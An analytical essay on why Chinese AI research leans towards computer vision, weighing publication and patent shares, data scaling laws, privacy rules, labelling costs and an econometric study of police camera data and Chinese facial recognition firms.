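Inventors patent what they consider worth protecting, which may differ from what researchers publish. *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision* (Rodriguez, Toney and Flagg, 2020) counted applications and granted patents from 2000 to 2019. Computer vision accounted for 37% of Chinese AI patents, 27% of those worldwide and 23% of American ones. China's RCA was therefore 37 / 27 = 1.37, almost the same as its current RCA for articles.

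The similarity is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the Chinese total comes largely from the last few years of the data, since China's yearly vision patent documents rose from 1,609 in 2016 to 14,545 in 2019. If vision's share of AI patents was rising everywhere in those years, part of the 1.37 comes from this late growth, as with the pooled arXiv scores.

Chinese patents come largely from the same people who write the papers. Of the 100 organisations with the most vision patents in China, 65 are universities, compared with three in the United States. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, also lists universities and state-owned companies such as State Grid among the leading holders in subfields that include vision. Chinese patent counts therefore partly repeat the evidence from university publications,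 whereas American counts mostly reflect companies' priorities.

Countries commonly favour particular fields of AI in their patents. CSET's *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* describes Japan as focused on control systems and South Korea on speech processing, with the United States more evenly spread. South Korea's articles, however, lean towards computer vision, so a country's patents and papers can have different focuses. The CSET paper also notes that observers have repeatedly questioned the quality of Chinese patents.

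Rodriguez and colleagues found that the United States led China among the 1% most-cited AI publications once they excluded vision research. ETO's current figures show a similar pattern.

### Whether language models have closed the gap

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, could have drawn Chinese researchers away from computer vision. Researchers published more than 130,000 English-language articles on these models between 2019 and 2024, and by ETO's count yearly output grew by 886%.

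Comparing successive editions of the Almanac does not reliably show how countries' shares changed over time. In the previous edition, for 2018 to 2023, China and the United States each had 18% of language processing articles. In the current one, China has 18% and the United States 15%. Only one year in six differs between the two editions. If each year had the same number of articles, the American share would have had to be about 18 points lower in 2024 than in 2018, which would leave almost nothing.

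The figures for highly cited AI articles have the same problem. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, put the United States ahead of China by 36% to 31%, but China now leads by 33% to 24%. ETO has since improved its information on authors' affiliations, which probably explains much of both changes.

Growth rates within the current edition are a better guide. If Chinese output grows by 101% and American output by 25%, the number of Chinese articles per American article rises by a factor of 2.01 / 1.25 = 1.61.

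| Subject | China's growth, 2019–2024 | US growth, 2019–2024 | Chinese articles per US article, 2024 compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 101% | 25% | × 1.61 |
| Robotics | 86% | 14% | × 1.63 |
| Natural language processing | 71% | 17% | × 1.46 |
| Large language models | 691% | 288% | × 2.04 |
| All AI | 119% | 35% | × 1.62 |

China gained on the United States in vision at almost the same rate as in AI overall, so its relative specialisation in vision was as strong in 2024 as in 2019. Vision's share of AI research fell similarly in both countries, by about 8% in China and 7% in the United States. In language processing as a whole, China gained more slowly than in AI overall, so the gap between its positions in vision and language grew slightly.

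Language models are the exception. China's output on them grew about twice as much as America's, and its 29% share in ETO's data gives a ratio of 1.16. This differs from the result for language processing partly because the two categories overlap less than their names suggest. China has more articles on language models (37,377) than on language processing (34,592), so ETO must file some of the language model articles only under other subjects.

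The ratio of 1.16 is also a little too high, because most articles on language models date from the end of the period, when China's share of all AI articles was probably above its six-year average of 25%. If that share had reached 28%, the ratio would be 1.04. China's share of articles on language models is therefore about the same as its share of all AI articles, well above its share of other language research but below its share of vision research.

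China has no such strength in highly cited articles on language models. It has 1.1 of them for every American one, compared with 1.4 in AI overall and 2.3 in vision.

Vision and language research are also merging. Work that combines vision, language and reasoning was among the areas with the most submissions at CVPR in 2026, alongside image and video generation. A paper on a model that answers questions about photographs can count as both vision and language research. As such papers become more common, China's ratios in the two subjects will tend to converge, even if researchers don't change what they work on.

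### Gaps in the counts

ETO compares vision with the rest of AI, whereas Klinger and colleagues compared it with all of computer science. Measured against all of computer science, China's RCA for vision would be higher than 1.4 if China has a smaller share of other computer science than of AI, and lower if it has a larger share. For example, the RCA would be 1.6 if China published 22% of all computer science articles, and about 1.2 if it published 30%. The 1.4 is also not comparable with the 1.7 from arXiv, which was for deep learning papers with above-median citations.

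Whole counting credits a joint article in full to every country involved, so the national shares add up to more than 100%. CSET found that collaborations between the two countries made up 24% of each one's highly cited AI publications in 2019. If each country had 100 such papers, there would be only 176 different papers between them. This double counting distorts the ratios only if collaboration is more common in some subjects than in others. Bianchini and colleagues also divided the credit between countries in their deep learning data, and the pattern hardly changed.

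Some articles don't list where their authors work but still count in the world total. The ten leading countries' shares of highly cited articles give a rough idea of how many, since they add up to 100% in vision but only 66% for language models. Missing affiliations probably explain part of that difference, and they would lower both China's and America's shares of language model research. Comparing the two countries with each other, as the table of growth rates does, largely avoids the problem.

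Poleg's dashboard, *U.S. vs. China AI Research by Topic*, uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and covers the twelve largest AI topics from 2021 to 2025. It leaves out every article without a known country. China leads the United States in most of the large applied topics, while the United States remains stronger in some newer areas.

The most serious gap is in Chinese-language research. ETO limits the Almanac to articles with English titles or abstracts because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. It advises particular care with figures about China. The missing literature is large. Ish and colleagues found 4,365 Chinese articles when they searched Scopus for "machine learning", and 10,733 when they searched CNKI, a Chinese scholarly database, for the equivalent Chinese term.

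Leaving these articles out changes China's RCA if researchers in different subjects choose English at different rates. Suppose China published as many AI articles in Chinese as in English, about 460,000. If 44% of the Chinese-language articles were on vision, the same share as in English, China's RCA in vision would be 1.3, slightly lower than now because the extra articles also raise vision's share of the world total. If 25% were on vision, it would be about 1.15. It would fall to 1 only if the share were about 10%.

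## How large image datasets could lead to more vision research

The data explanation depends on five steps, and a failure at any of them would leave China with many images but no extra vision papers:

1. People and cameras produce images. Companies in other countries may hold just as many, however, and thousands of frames from one camera may show almost the same scene.
2. Someone lawfully collects the images for training. Privacy law may forbid this, or the owner may refuse to share them with researchers.
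3. Workers label the images. Labels cost money, and foreign companies can hire cheap labour too.
4. Models trained on more images make fewer errors. The improvement may be too small to matter.
5. Researchers move into vision. Companies may instead use their data without publishing anything, and researchers may not need it.

A country's data advantage depends on how many images it can collect and label. If it has four times as many images as its rival but can collect and label only a quarter as large a share, both countries train on the same number.

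### How errors fall as data grow

Researchers often describe the relation between data and error with a power law:

error = a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples, a depends on the task and the model, and b measures how quickly extra data reduce the error. Quadrupling the data cuts the error by about a third if b = 0.3 (4^(−0.3) = 0.66) and by 13% if b = 0.1 (4^(−0.1) = 0.87).

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured b for several tasks at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They trained models on subsets of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the best model size for each subset. The last two columns below follow from their values of b.

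| Task | b | Error left after four times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 65% | 9 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 66% | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 84% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character of a text | 0.094 | 88% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word of a text | 0.066 | 91% | 39,000 times |

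For the two prediction tasks, "error" means a score based on how much probability the model gave to the right answer, so those rows are not strictly comparable with the others. Images had a b of 0.35 on the same kind of score, still far above the b for text. Part of the gap probably exists because no model can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next.

The power law held only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, models did no better than guessing. As datasets grow, wrong labels and ambiguous pictures should eventually stop the error from falling, although Hestness and colleagues had not reached that point on any real task. They also found that better network designs lowered the multiplier a but left the exponent b unchanged.

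### Newer results for images

By 2025 researchers had come much closer to the flat end of the curve. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models at Google DeepMind on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs of web images and texts. Every model saw 100 billion examples, so those with smaller datasets saw each pair more often. Their error rates on ImageNet were 29.6%, 25.6% and 24.9% respectively, which imply a b of about 0.06 for the first tenfold increase in data and 0.01 for the second. The models were not trained on ImageNet's labels, so these error rates are not exactly comparable with Baidu's.

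The last tenfold increase in data did help with less common material. The models' error rate in identifying where in the world a household object was photographed fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. More Chinese images should therefore make a model better at recognising Chinese streets, food and products, even if its score on the usual tests hardly changes.

Another problem with camera footage is repetition. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained networks without labels on seven image collections and on random samples of each, keeping the total amount of training the same. A model trained on 1.5% of a set of 51 million satellite images reached 92.2% accuracy on later tests, compared with 89.1% for a model trained on the whole set. Small samples also beat the full collection for first-person video from wearable cameras, while sample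 size made little difference for Waymo's driving footage. But ImageNet's pictures vary far more, and removing half of them lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points at moderate and high amounts of training.

None of the seven collections was surveillance video. But footage from a fixed camera that films the same junction all day is probably more like the repetitive collections than like ImageNet, so the number of cameras in a country is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from their footage.

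Results from specialised images also vary. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), a power law fitted to results from 5,000 to 1 million satellite images had an exponent of just 0.03, which means that four times the data would reduce the training error by about 4%. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) warns that power laws often hold only in a narrow range, and that some models get worse at their final task as the data grow.

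### The case for a Chinese data advantage

The best-known advocate of a Chinese data advantage is Kai-Fu Lee, an AI scientist who became a venture capitalist in Beijing. In 2017 he and the analyst Paul Triolo argued that a very good scientist with a lot of data will outperform a brilliant one with little. According to Axios' *New paper* (2017), their evidence included that Chinese people paid by phone 50 times as much as Americans and used phones to order food 10 times as much. Lee extended the argument in his book *AI Superpowers*. According to Fortune's summary (2018), he wrote that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers with vast data matter more than geniuses.

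Neither part of this argument explains why China would produce more vision papers. Records of payments and meal orders are tabular data, which can train a model to recommend a restaurant or assess a loan but not to recognise a face. If implementation now matters more than discovery, a country with plenty of data should have more AI products, but not necessarily more research. Lee himself qualified the argument in an interview with McKinsey. He said that much Chinese business data was not yet digitised or well organised, and estimated that the United States was at least five years ahead in that area. He treated "perception AI", which uses cameras and other sensors, as a separate category, and it is the one closest to computer vision.

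Goldfarb and Trefler (2018) give a more careful economic argument in *AI and International Trade*. They start from the textbook rule that prediction accuracy improves with the square root of the number of observations (b = 0.5). Under that rule, returns diminish, so a company with a billion examples should gain little from another billion.

More data can still help with rare cases. Google and Microsoft each have billions of searches, but Microsoft may have seen an unusual query only two or three times, so Google, which has seen it more often, can answer it better. If users choose a search engine by how well it handles unusual queries, Google gains users, who supply more data. The DeepMind results fit this explanation because the extra images helped most with uncommon material. A Chinese company with more video of rare traffic accidents, for example, might well build a better driving system.

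But this loop depends on customers, which university laboratories don't have. It would raise China's output of vision papers only if companies published their work, shared their data or hired so many vision specialists that universities trained more of them.

### The case against

Matt Sheehan's *Much Ado About Data* (MacroPolo, 2019) compared China and the United States on five dimensions and rejected the idea that China simply has "more" data. The source for his conclusion about quantity is *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, a South China Morning Post report on his analysis.

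| Dimension | Sheehan's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Tied | China has more users at home, but American platforms have users worldwide |
| Depth | China ahead | Phones record more of daily life, such as meals, payments and bicycle trips |
| Quality | US ahead | Records are more accurate, and more of them are in digital form |
| Diversity | US ahead | Users come from many more countries and language groups |
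| Access | China ahead in public spaces | Cities let companies use their camera feeds |

When Sheehan describes the depth of China's data, he mostly means records of what people buy and do. Only his point about access to data is directly about images, and he qualified it by noting that many of the installed cameras had no AI technology. Many of those that did could not store their data well or combine it with other systems.

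Estimates of how much data each country has depend on which users one counts. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, used the number of mobile phone users, 1.4 billion in China and 417 million in the United States, as a rough measure of a country's data. If every user supplied the same number of usable images and b were 0.3, Chinese models would make about 30% fewer errors. Sheehan instead compared WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, which had 1.1 billion users, with Facebook, which had 2.3 billion. On the same assumptions, Facebook's models would make 20% fewer errors than WeChat's.

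Population alone also leads to some wrong predictions. Bloomberg View's *Is China Destined to Dominate Tech?* points out that India has nearly as many internet users as China, so it should have a similar advantage. India's publications do lean towards vision, though its highly cited articles don't. South Korea also leans towards vision, even though its population is a small fraction of either country's. The timing fits poorly too, because vision was already the largest AI topic among Chinese academics in 2011, the year Tencent launched WeChat.

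Ding's index of overall AI capability gave equal weight to hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 against the United States' 33 and led only in data. Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each other factor for the two scores to be equal; using the figures in his table, the multiple is about 5.2. The index measures general AI capability rather than the number of papers, and it uses phone users as a measure of data, which Ding acknowledged is crude. China's restrictions on moving data across its borders reserve the domestic market's data for Chinese companies but, as Ding noted, make it harder to pool data with anyone abroad.

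In *Messier than Oil*, a study of military AI, CSET argues against comparing countries by total data of any kind. Data helps when it has already been stored, cleaned and labelled for a particular use, and data for one use may be worthless for another. A billion selfies, for instance, would do little to improve a system that inspects welds. On this view, it is more useful to compare collections for the same task, such as collections of faces, traffic or medical scans.

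A speaker in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026) said that Beijing compels companies to share "important data" with the state. The speaker gave software flaws and genetic records as examples. A company's duty to share data with the government does not give university researchers a right to see it.

### Privacy rules before and after 2021

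Looser privacy rules would make image data easier to collect. Goldfarb and Trefler argue that such rules can favour a country's AI industry much as lax environmental rules can favour its factories. As evidence that privacy rules matter, they cite a study which found that online advertising in Europe became about 65% less effective after stricter rules arrived in 2004. They add that strict rules might increase the supply of data by making people more willing to share it, but that the evidence so far suggests the opposite.

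China's rules were already in dispute by 2018. That January the government issued a national standard on personal information. The standard was not a law, but one analyst cited by Ding considered it more demanding than Europe's data protection regulation. According to the China-Britain Business Council, Lee expected China to adopt a law similar to the European one but weaker.

The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, and sets stricter conditions for sensitive data such as face scans. Anyone who installs cameras in public places may use the images only for public security, unless the people in them separately agree to another use. A shopping centre can therefore no longer assume it may give its security video to a laboratory to train models.

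Data protection tightened less for the state. The Diplomat (2023) described increasingly intense enforcement, but with a "blind spot" in favour of public bodies. After 2021, any remaining advantage from loose rules therefore went mainly to government agencies and whoever worked for them.

Publication data give little support to the idea that loose privacy rules are the main cause of China's specialisation in vision. If they were, the specialisation should have weakened after the 2021 privacy law, but it was as strong in 2024 as in 2019. This test is not decisive, because researchers may have kept using images collected before the law. Vision also makes up a slightly larger share of AI articles in Britain, Germany and France than in the United States, even though Goldfarb and Trefler judged European rules much stricter than American or Chinese ones.

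### The cost of labels

Cheap labelling labour is a more specific advantage than a large population. Reed Smith's *China's advantage in AI is more subtle*, a law firm's note on a report in The Economist, argues that raw data are of little use to a model until someone labels them, and that China had enough cheap labour to do this efficiently. Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company, spent over $30 million on labelled data in three years. If each label cost five cents, an invented price, that would buy 600 million labels. A rival paying ten cents a label would get half as many for the same money, and with b = 0.3 its error would be 23% higher.

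Low-cost image labelling would be an advantage, but companies elsewhere can send images to workers in low-wage countries, so the advantage depends on more than where a company is based. Megvii owned the labels it bought, so they could help other researchers only if it released them.

Labels have also become less important. The DeepMind models learned from the captions and page titles that already accompanied images on the web. Barseghyan and colleagues trained their networks to match different views of the same image, and needed labels only for the tests afterwards. Cheap labour could therefore have encouraged vision research more in the 2010s than it does now.

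### From better models to more papers

The last step, from more data to more published research, gets the least attention in this debate, although it is the one that would produce the specialisation. More data make a model more accurate, but greater accuracy alone isn't enough for a paper. Researchers publish new methods, and more data can either remove the need for a new method or make one possible.

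A company can use data in place of new methods when it can reduce its errors just by collecting more images. With Baidu's value of b for images, a new network design that cut the error by a third would have the same effect as nearly four times the data. A laboratory with few images has a strong reason to look for such a design, while a company with plenty can do without it. If this were the main effect, countries short of data would publish more on vision methods.

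Researchers can also develop methods with few images. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare network designs on small datasets, because a design that does better there should keep its advantage on larger ones. The dataset only has to be large enough for error to fall as a power law as images are added, which for ImageNet meant about 25,000 images. Any university can get that many from a public benchmark dataset.

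Large private collections matter more for problems that researchers cannot study with small ones. Tracking one person through a city, for example, is hard to study without footage of the same people from many cameras. The data explanation is most plausible for subjects of this kind, such as face recognition and tracking, and least plausible for general methods of image classification. Data could also lead to more research indirectly, if companies use it to build better models, win business with them and then hire vision graduates.

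### Why not language as well?

Text is also unstructured data, but neither the 2018 study nor later counts show that China specialises in language research. A general abundance of unstructured data therefore cannot explain why China leans towards vision research.

China is short of openly available text, which could explain why its data would favour vision research over language research. Chinese makes up 5.2% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and English 43.2%, according to Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025). But Chinese people also write an enormous amount in private apps, and the companies that run those apps hold that text. If private data count, China has plenty of text and should specialise in language. Excluding private data would also exclude most of China's camera footage and platform photographs, which make up most of its supposed advantage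 in images.

A better argument for the data explanation is that extra data help more with images than with text. In Baidu's results, quadrupling the data reduced the error by 35% for images but by only 9% for word prediction. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used similar curves to estimate that speech recognition would need 33 times as much data to reach a target accuracy, and character prediction 971 times as much. A country with a few times more data than its rivals might therefore have had a useful lead in images but almost none in text.

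If this defence is right, a country with abundant recordings should also specialise in speech research, because models improved with more data almost exactly as fast on speech as on images. The 2018 comparison did not include sound among its ten subjects, so it does not test this prediction. If China does not specialise in speech research, the explanation would have to depend on something specific to images, and the only such advantage on Sheehan's list is access to cameras in public spaces.

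## Police camera data and Chinese facial recognition firms

Police forces in China record huge amounts of street video, and a company normally gets access to it only by working for them. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tests whether that video helps a company beyond the money it earns from the contract. It compares facial recognition firms whose first police contract came from a place with many cameras with those whose first came from a place with few. Over the next three years, the first group released about two more commercial software products per firm than the second. This is the strongest causal evidence for any part of the data explanation.

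### One set of data, two kinds of software

A firm that takes on police work could easily end up with fewer products for everyone else. An engineer who spends the week on a police system can't spend it on one for shops, and the same goes for the firm's computers. Data are different, because a firm can train both systems on the same video. Beraja and colleagues put this into two production functions:

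q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g; X, C)

Here q_c is the firm's output of commercial software and q_g is its output of government software. Government data (d_g) and private data (d_p) appear in both lines, as does s, which covers other inputs a firm can use for both kinds of software, such as its tools for managing large datasets. Staff and equipment are split into n_c and n_g because they can serve only one kind of product at a time. X stands for the firm's characteristics, and C for features of the contract other than data, such as political connections.

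If two identical firms win contracts that differ only in the amount of data, the effect on commercial output per unit of extra data is:

Δq_c/Δd_g = ∂F_c/∂d_g + (∂F_c/∂d_p)(Δd_p/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂s)(Δs/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂n_c)(Δn_c/Δd_g)

The first term is the direct benefit of training commercial software on police data. The second is negative if the firm collects less private data because it now has the government's. The third is positive if handling so much video teaches the firm to manage data better, and the fourth is negative if police work takes staff away from commercial products. The total could therefore be positive or negative.

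Facial recognition is a good candidate for a positive total effect because police and shops want similar things from it. A police force may want to follow one face across several cameras, while a shop may want to know whether a visitor has been there before. David Yang, one of the three economists, called this "algorithm spillover" in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*. A firm whose contract forbids it to reuse the footage may still be able to reuse a network trained on it, and the economic model treats reusing the footage and reusing the network as the same.

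### Contracts, cameras and software records

Beraja and colleagues found 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, mostly through Tianyancha, a database of Chinese companies. These include specialists such as Yitu, the camera maker Hikvision and the AI units of conglomerates such as Baidu. From a Ministry of Finance database, they took 2,997,105 contracts that governments at all levels had signed between 2013 and 2019. Public security agencies, which include the police, border control and some offices for "smart city" management, had signed 410,510 of these. The researchers then matched contracts to firms and found 28,023 public security contracts with at least one facial recognition firm.

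Most of the 7,837 firms never won a government contract. The main comparison covers the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency.

To estimate how much video came with each contract, the economists used 5,837 other contracts under which local governments had bought surveillance cameras. From these they calculated how many cameras each prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) had bought per resident by a given date. They classed a contract as data-rich if the prefecture was above the median on this measure when the agency signed it, and data-scarce if it was below. The first contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532.

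The study counted cameras per person because a dense network films the same people repeatedly, and a system learning to match faces needs several views of each face from different angles. Repetitive footage can be nearly useless for training a general vision network. Using the total number of cameras instead didn't change the results.

Beraja and colleagues measured each firm's software output by counting the products it registered with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which requires firms to register new releases and major upgrades. To check the register, they looked up the 103 releases Megvii listed when it applied to go public, and found all of them.

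The researchers labelled 13,000 software products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by customer and function. For example, a "visual recognition system for smart retail" is classed as commercial software, and a system for monitoring main roads is classed as government software. Products with no obvious customer went into a general category. On products held back for testing, the network had a median accuracy of 72% for the type of customer and 98% for the function of the software.

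An error rate of 28% is high, and it could matter because data-rich contracts also led to more government software. If the network labelled some of that software as commercial, the contracts would appear to have a larger effect on commercial software than they did. But mislabelling could explain the whole result only if it affected nearly two in five of the extra government products. Beraja and colleagues report that the network recognised government software very accurately and more often put commercial products in the general category. The results also held when they repeated the analysis using only products the network had classified with more confidence.

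### How the triple difference works

A simple comparison of firms before and after a contract would mix up the effect of the contract with the growth of the whole industry. Comparing firms that have contracts with firms that don't would mix it up with whatever made the police choose them. A triple difference removes both problems in steps. In this invented example, firm A wins a data-rich contract in 2015 and firm B a data-scarce one in 2016:

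| | Commercial products before the contract | Three years later | Increase | Increase over the same years at firms still without a contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, data-rich | 10 | 23 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Firm B, data-scarce | 8 | 17 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The first difference is each firm's increase, 13 for A and 9 for B. The second subtracts the growth of firms without a contract in the same years, which leaves 8 for A and 6 for B. The third is A's figure minus B's, or 2 products. This is the estimated effect of having more data, provided that A and B would otherwise have gained equally from a police contract.

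The actual regression does this for hundreds of firms at once:

y_it = Σ_T β1_T · T_it · Data_i + Σ_T β2_T · T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

y_it is the total number of commercial products that firm i has released by half-year t. T_it is the number of half-years before or after the firm's first contract, and Data_i is 1 if that contract was data-rich. α_t controls for growth common to all firms, and γ_i controls for permanent differences between them. β2_T gives output in each half-year around a data-scarce contract, and β1_T gives the additional output around a data-rich one.

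This is a much better design than the single China variable in the 2018 study. Access to data varies among hundreds of Chinese firms, so anything that affects them all equally, such as national AI policy or the school system, cannot explain differences between them.

### Two more commercial products in three years

The table shows the estimates, with standard errors in brackets. All of them are relative to the half-year just before the contract.

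| Time from first contract | Commercial products, data-scarce contract | Extra commercial products, data-rich contract | Extra government products, data-rich contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years before | −0.24 (0.23) | 0.63 (0.54) | −0.28 (0.62) |
| 1 year before | −0.20 (0.23) | 0.35 (0.46) | −0.21 (0.54) |
| 6 months after | 1.66 (0.25) | 0.50 (0.45) | 0.86 (0.52) |
| 1 year after | 2.22 (0.26) | 0.97 (0.45) | 0.82 (0.52) |
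| 18 months after | 3.12 (0.29) | 0.53 (0.47) | 1.02 (0.54) |
| 2 years after | 4.02 (0.31) | 0.82 (0.49) | 1.15 (0.57) |
| 2.5 years after | 4.86 (0.34) | 1.21 (0.52) | 1.80 (0.59) |
| 3 years after | 5.81 (0.38) | 1.86 (0.55) | 2.91 (0.64) |

After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had released 1.86 more commercial products than they would have with data-scarce ones (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9). This is an increase of about 20% over their average of 9.4 commercial products before their first contract. They also released 2.9 more government software products. Beraja and colleagues report this as a 51.9% increase, but it is 37% of the pre-contract average of 7.8 in their table.

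The effect built up slowly and unevenly. The commercial gap is first distinguishable from zero after a year, but no longer is at 18 months, although Harvard Magazine described the effect as almost immediate. The estimate fell from 0.97 to 0.53 in that half-year. Because the outcome is a running total, a real drop would mean that firms with data-scarce contracts caught up a little, but with standard errors near 0.5, it could easily be noise. The estimate at three years is much firmer.

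In the three years after a police contract, firms with data-scarce contracts gained 5.8 commercial products, about three quarters of the 7.7 gained by firms with data-rich contracts. Some of the growth common to both groups may have causes other than the contracts, since firms may win contracts when they are already expanding. Some may also come from data, because a data-scarce contract still brings some video.

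The two extra commercial products are the difference between two groups of firms that both had police contracts, which is why the result is evidence about the role of data. *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, a summary by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrongly describes them as the difference between firms with a government contract and firms without one.

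The total effect on the industry looks modest. An extra 1.86 commercial products for each of the 387 firms with data-rich first contracts comes to about 720 products over three years. Chinese firms had produced 33,340 AI software products by 2014. However, the estimate counts major and minor products equally and excludes any effect of data that came with the other contracts.

### Explanations other than data

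Firms with data-rich contracts were larger to begin with. They were on average two and a half years older, had $35 million in capital compared with $20 million for the others, and had already released more software. The regression removes permanent differences between firms, but stronger firms might have grown faster anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore allowed growth to vary with an index of each firm's age, capital, funding rounds and earlier software, and the estimate barely changed.

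The estimates for the years before the contract also give little sign that stronger growth led firms to data-rich contracts. If it had, those firms should already have been pulling ahead, but the estimates fall slightly, from 0.63 two years before the contract to zero just before it. The standard errors are too large to rule out a small difference in either direction.

One of their arguments against selection is weaker. They repeated the analysis with all police contracts as the data-rich group and contracts from other public bodies, such as banks and schools, as the data-scarce group, and got similar results. They argue that selection can't explain both results, because the kinds of firm that won police contracts were often not the kinds that won data-rich ones. For example, they say firms with data-rich contracts had less capital, $13 million against $61 million. But their summary table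 shows the opposite, with the figures of $35 million and $20 million given above. In that table, firms with police contracts and firms with data-rich ones were both older, better capitalised and more productive than their comparison firms. If the table is right, the same kind of selection could have produced both results.

The contracts themselves may also differ in more than data. Beraja and colleagues tested several possibilities:

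| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data-rich contracts pay more | Control for the value of the contract | Little change |
| They open up richer local markets | Control for the prefecture's GDP per person | Little change |
| They involve different tasks | Control for how far the contract's wording differs from that of non-police contracts | Little change |
| They improve a firm's reputation | Look only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary | Effect remains |
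| They bring political ties in the most important cities | Leave out Beijing and Shanghai | Effect remains |
| They go to firms with local connections | Leave out contracts in a firm's home province | Effect remains |

The economists combined the first three controls (value, GDP and wording) into a single index, which makes them less thorough than they look. The index controls only for a weighted mixture of the three, so one of them could still matter if it varies differently from the others. A regression with three separate controls would be more convincing, especially for testing money, the main alternative explanation to data.

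Later contracts raise a similar problem, because the study controls only for the value of the first contract, while the estimated effect includes everything that followed from it. A firm that does well in a city full of cameras may win several more police contracts, each with its own revenue and video. Beraja and colleagues count this as part of the effect, which is reasonable for measuring how a data-rich start affects a firm. But revenue from the later contracts may have produced some of the two extra products.

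The reputation test is clever, because customers should already know the quality of a firm whose parent has worked for the government, but it can't rule out every local benefit. A city that buys many cameras might also subsidise AI companies or help them recruit, and a subsidiary could gain from that even if its parent was already well known.

Data-rich contracts also attracted more bidders and lower prices. CSIS reads this as a sign that firms know the data are valuable. The bids are consistent with that, although firms might also accept less money for a contract in a rich city where they hope to find other customers.

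Firms might also have released more commercial products because they had learned to handle data, but unlike the other alternative explanations, this one is itself an effect of data. Firms evidently did learn, since they released more software for storing, transmitting and managing data after data-rich contracts. To test whether this explained the commercial products, Beraja and colleagues allowed growth to vary with how much data management software a firm had produced before its contract. The estimate hardly changed, and they concluded that reusing the data or the trained algorithms had an important direct effect. But past output is only a rough guide to how much a firm could still learn, since a firm with no data management software in 2014 might have had the most to gain from a large police project.

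### What the camera counts and software records can miss

Beraja and colleagues inferred firms' access to training data from the number of cameras that the local government had bought. They did not observe police passing video to a firm. One contract in the sample, with a police department in Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. They treat this as access to those images, but the requirement could also be a specification for equipment that runs on police premises, where the firm's engineers might never copy anything. Harvard Magazine writes more cautiously that the contracts "presumably" came with access to video.

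The contract records may also name the wrong company. Caixin Global's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019) quotes an industry expert who had found no case of Megvii working directly with the police. The expert said Megvii usually sold its technology to system integrators, companies that combine parts from several suppliers and deal with the customer. The contract would then name the integrator, and Megvii might or might not see the footage.

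Random mistakes of this kind would make data-rich and data-scarce contracts look more alike than they are, so the true effect could be larger than two products. Systematic differences between the contracts are a more serious problem. Police forces with many cameras may ask for more difficult work, such as tracking people live across a whole city, and a firm may learn more from a demanding customer even if it keeps none of the data. Controlling for the wording of contracts would account for only part of this. If demanding customers are the cause, the result supports the policy explanation more than the data explanation.

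The standard errors may also be somewhat too small. Beraja and colleagues clustered them by parent company, but the number of cameras varies by prefecture, and firms that start out with the same police force are exposed to the same local conditions. Clustering by both parent company and prefecture would show how much this matters.

Software registrations are a better measure than the camera counts because they record what firms produced. But they don't measure how new or useful the products are, and one firm may register as three products what another registers as one. Beraja and colleagues found that firms with more software had higher market values. The effect also remained when they counted only major releases, or only video-based facial recognition, which needs the most data. These checks make it unlikely that minor updates produced the result.

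### From software to research papers

The study's main limitation as an explanation for China's specialisation in vision research is that it measures software, which a firm can sell without publishing anything. Universities and institutes, which account for most of the papers in the 2018 study, don't appear among the contractors. Police data could affect their research only indirectly, through joint projects with firms or through students who choose vision because firms are hiring.

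Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, extended the argument to deep learning research as a hypothesis. They expect surveillance data to help Chinese researchers and censorship and political control to hold them back, and they leave open which effect is larger. As an example of the restrictions, they note that in 2013 Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the Chinese internet and $14.50 for the worldwide one. A university laboratory needs to follow foreign research, while a software firm can sell to Chinese shops without following it closely, so state surveillance could affect papers less than products, or even in the opposite direction.

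Karpa and colleagues also suggest why the data advantage might be confined to images of people. Drawing on earlier work by Xiang, they argue that security agencies have strong incentives to share data with technology firms, while other local officials fear getting into trouble for doing so. Researchers on self-driving cars, robotics and speech therefore have data of mixed quality, often worse than in the United States or Europe. This fits the publication counts, in which China leans towards vision but not towards robotics or autonomy, and would also explain why China might not specialise in speech.

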